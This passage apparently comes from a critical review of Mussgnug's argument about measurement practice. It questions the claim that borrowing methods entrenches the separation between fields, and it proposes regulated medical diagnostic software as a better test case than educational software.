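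Mussgnug accepts that checking measurements properly would improve on current practice, so the argument gives developers no excuse to stop checking. Its weakest part is the claim that borrowing methods entrenches the separation between fields. Educational software illustrates this claim but doesn't establish it, because nobody knows how its developers would have behaved if critics had not offered them the methods. Medicine might provide a better test, because regulators already treat much diagnostic software as a medical device, which puts its makers inside the field whether or not they want to be there. If Mussgnug is right, we would expect those developers to ask harder questions about what they are measuring than developers of educational software do, including in work that no regulator inspects.
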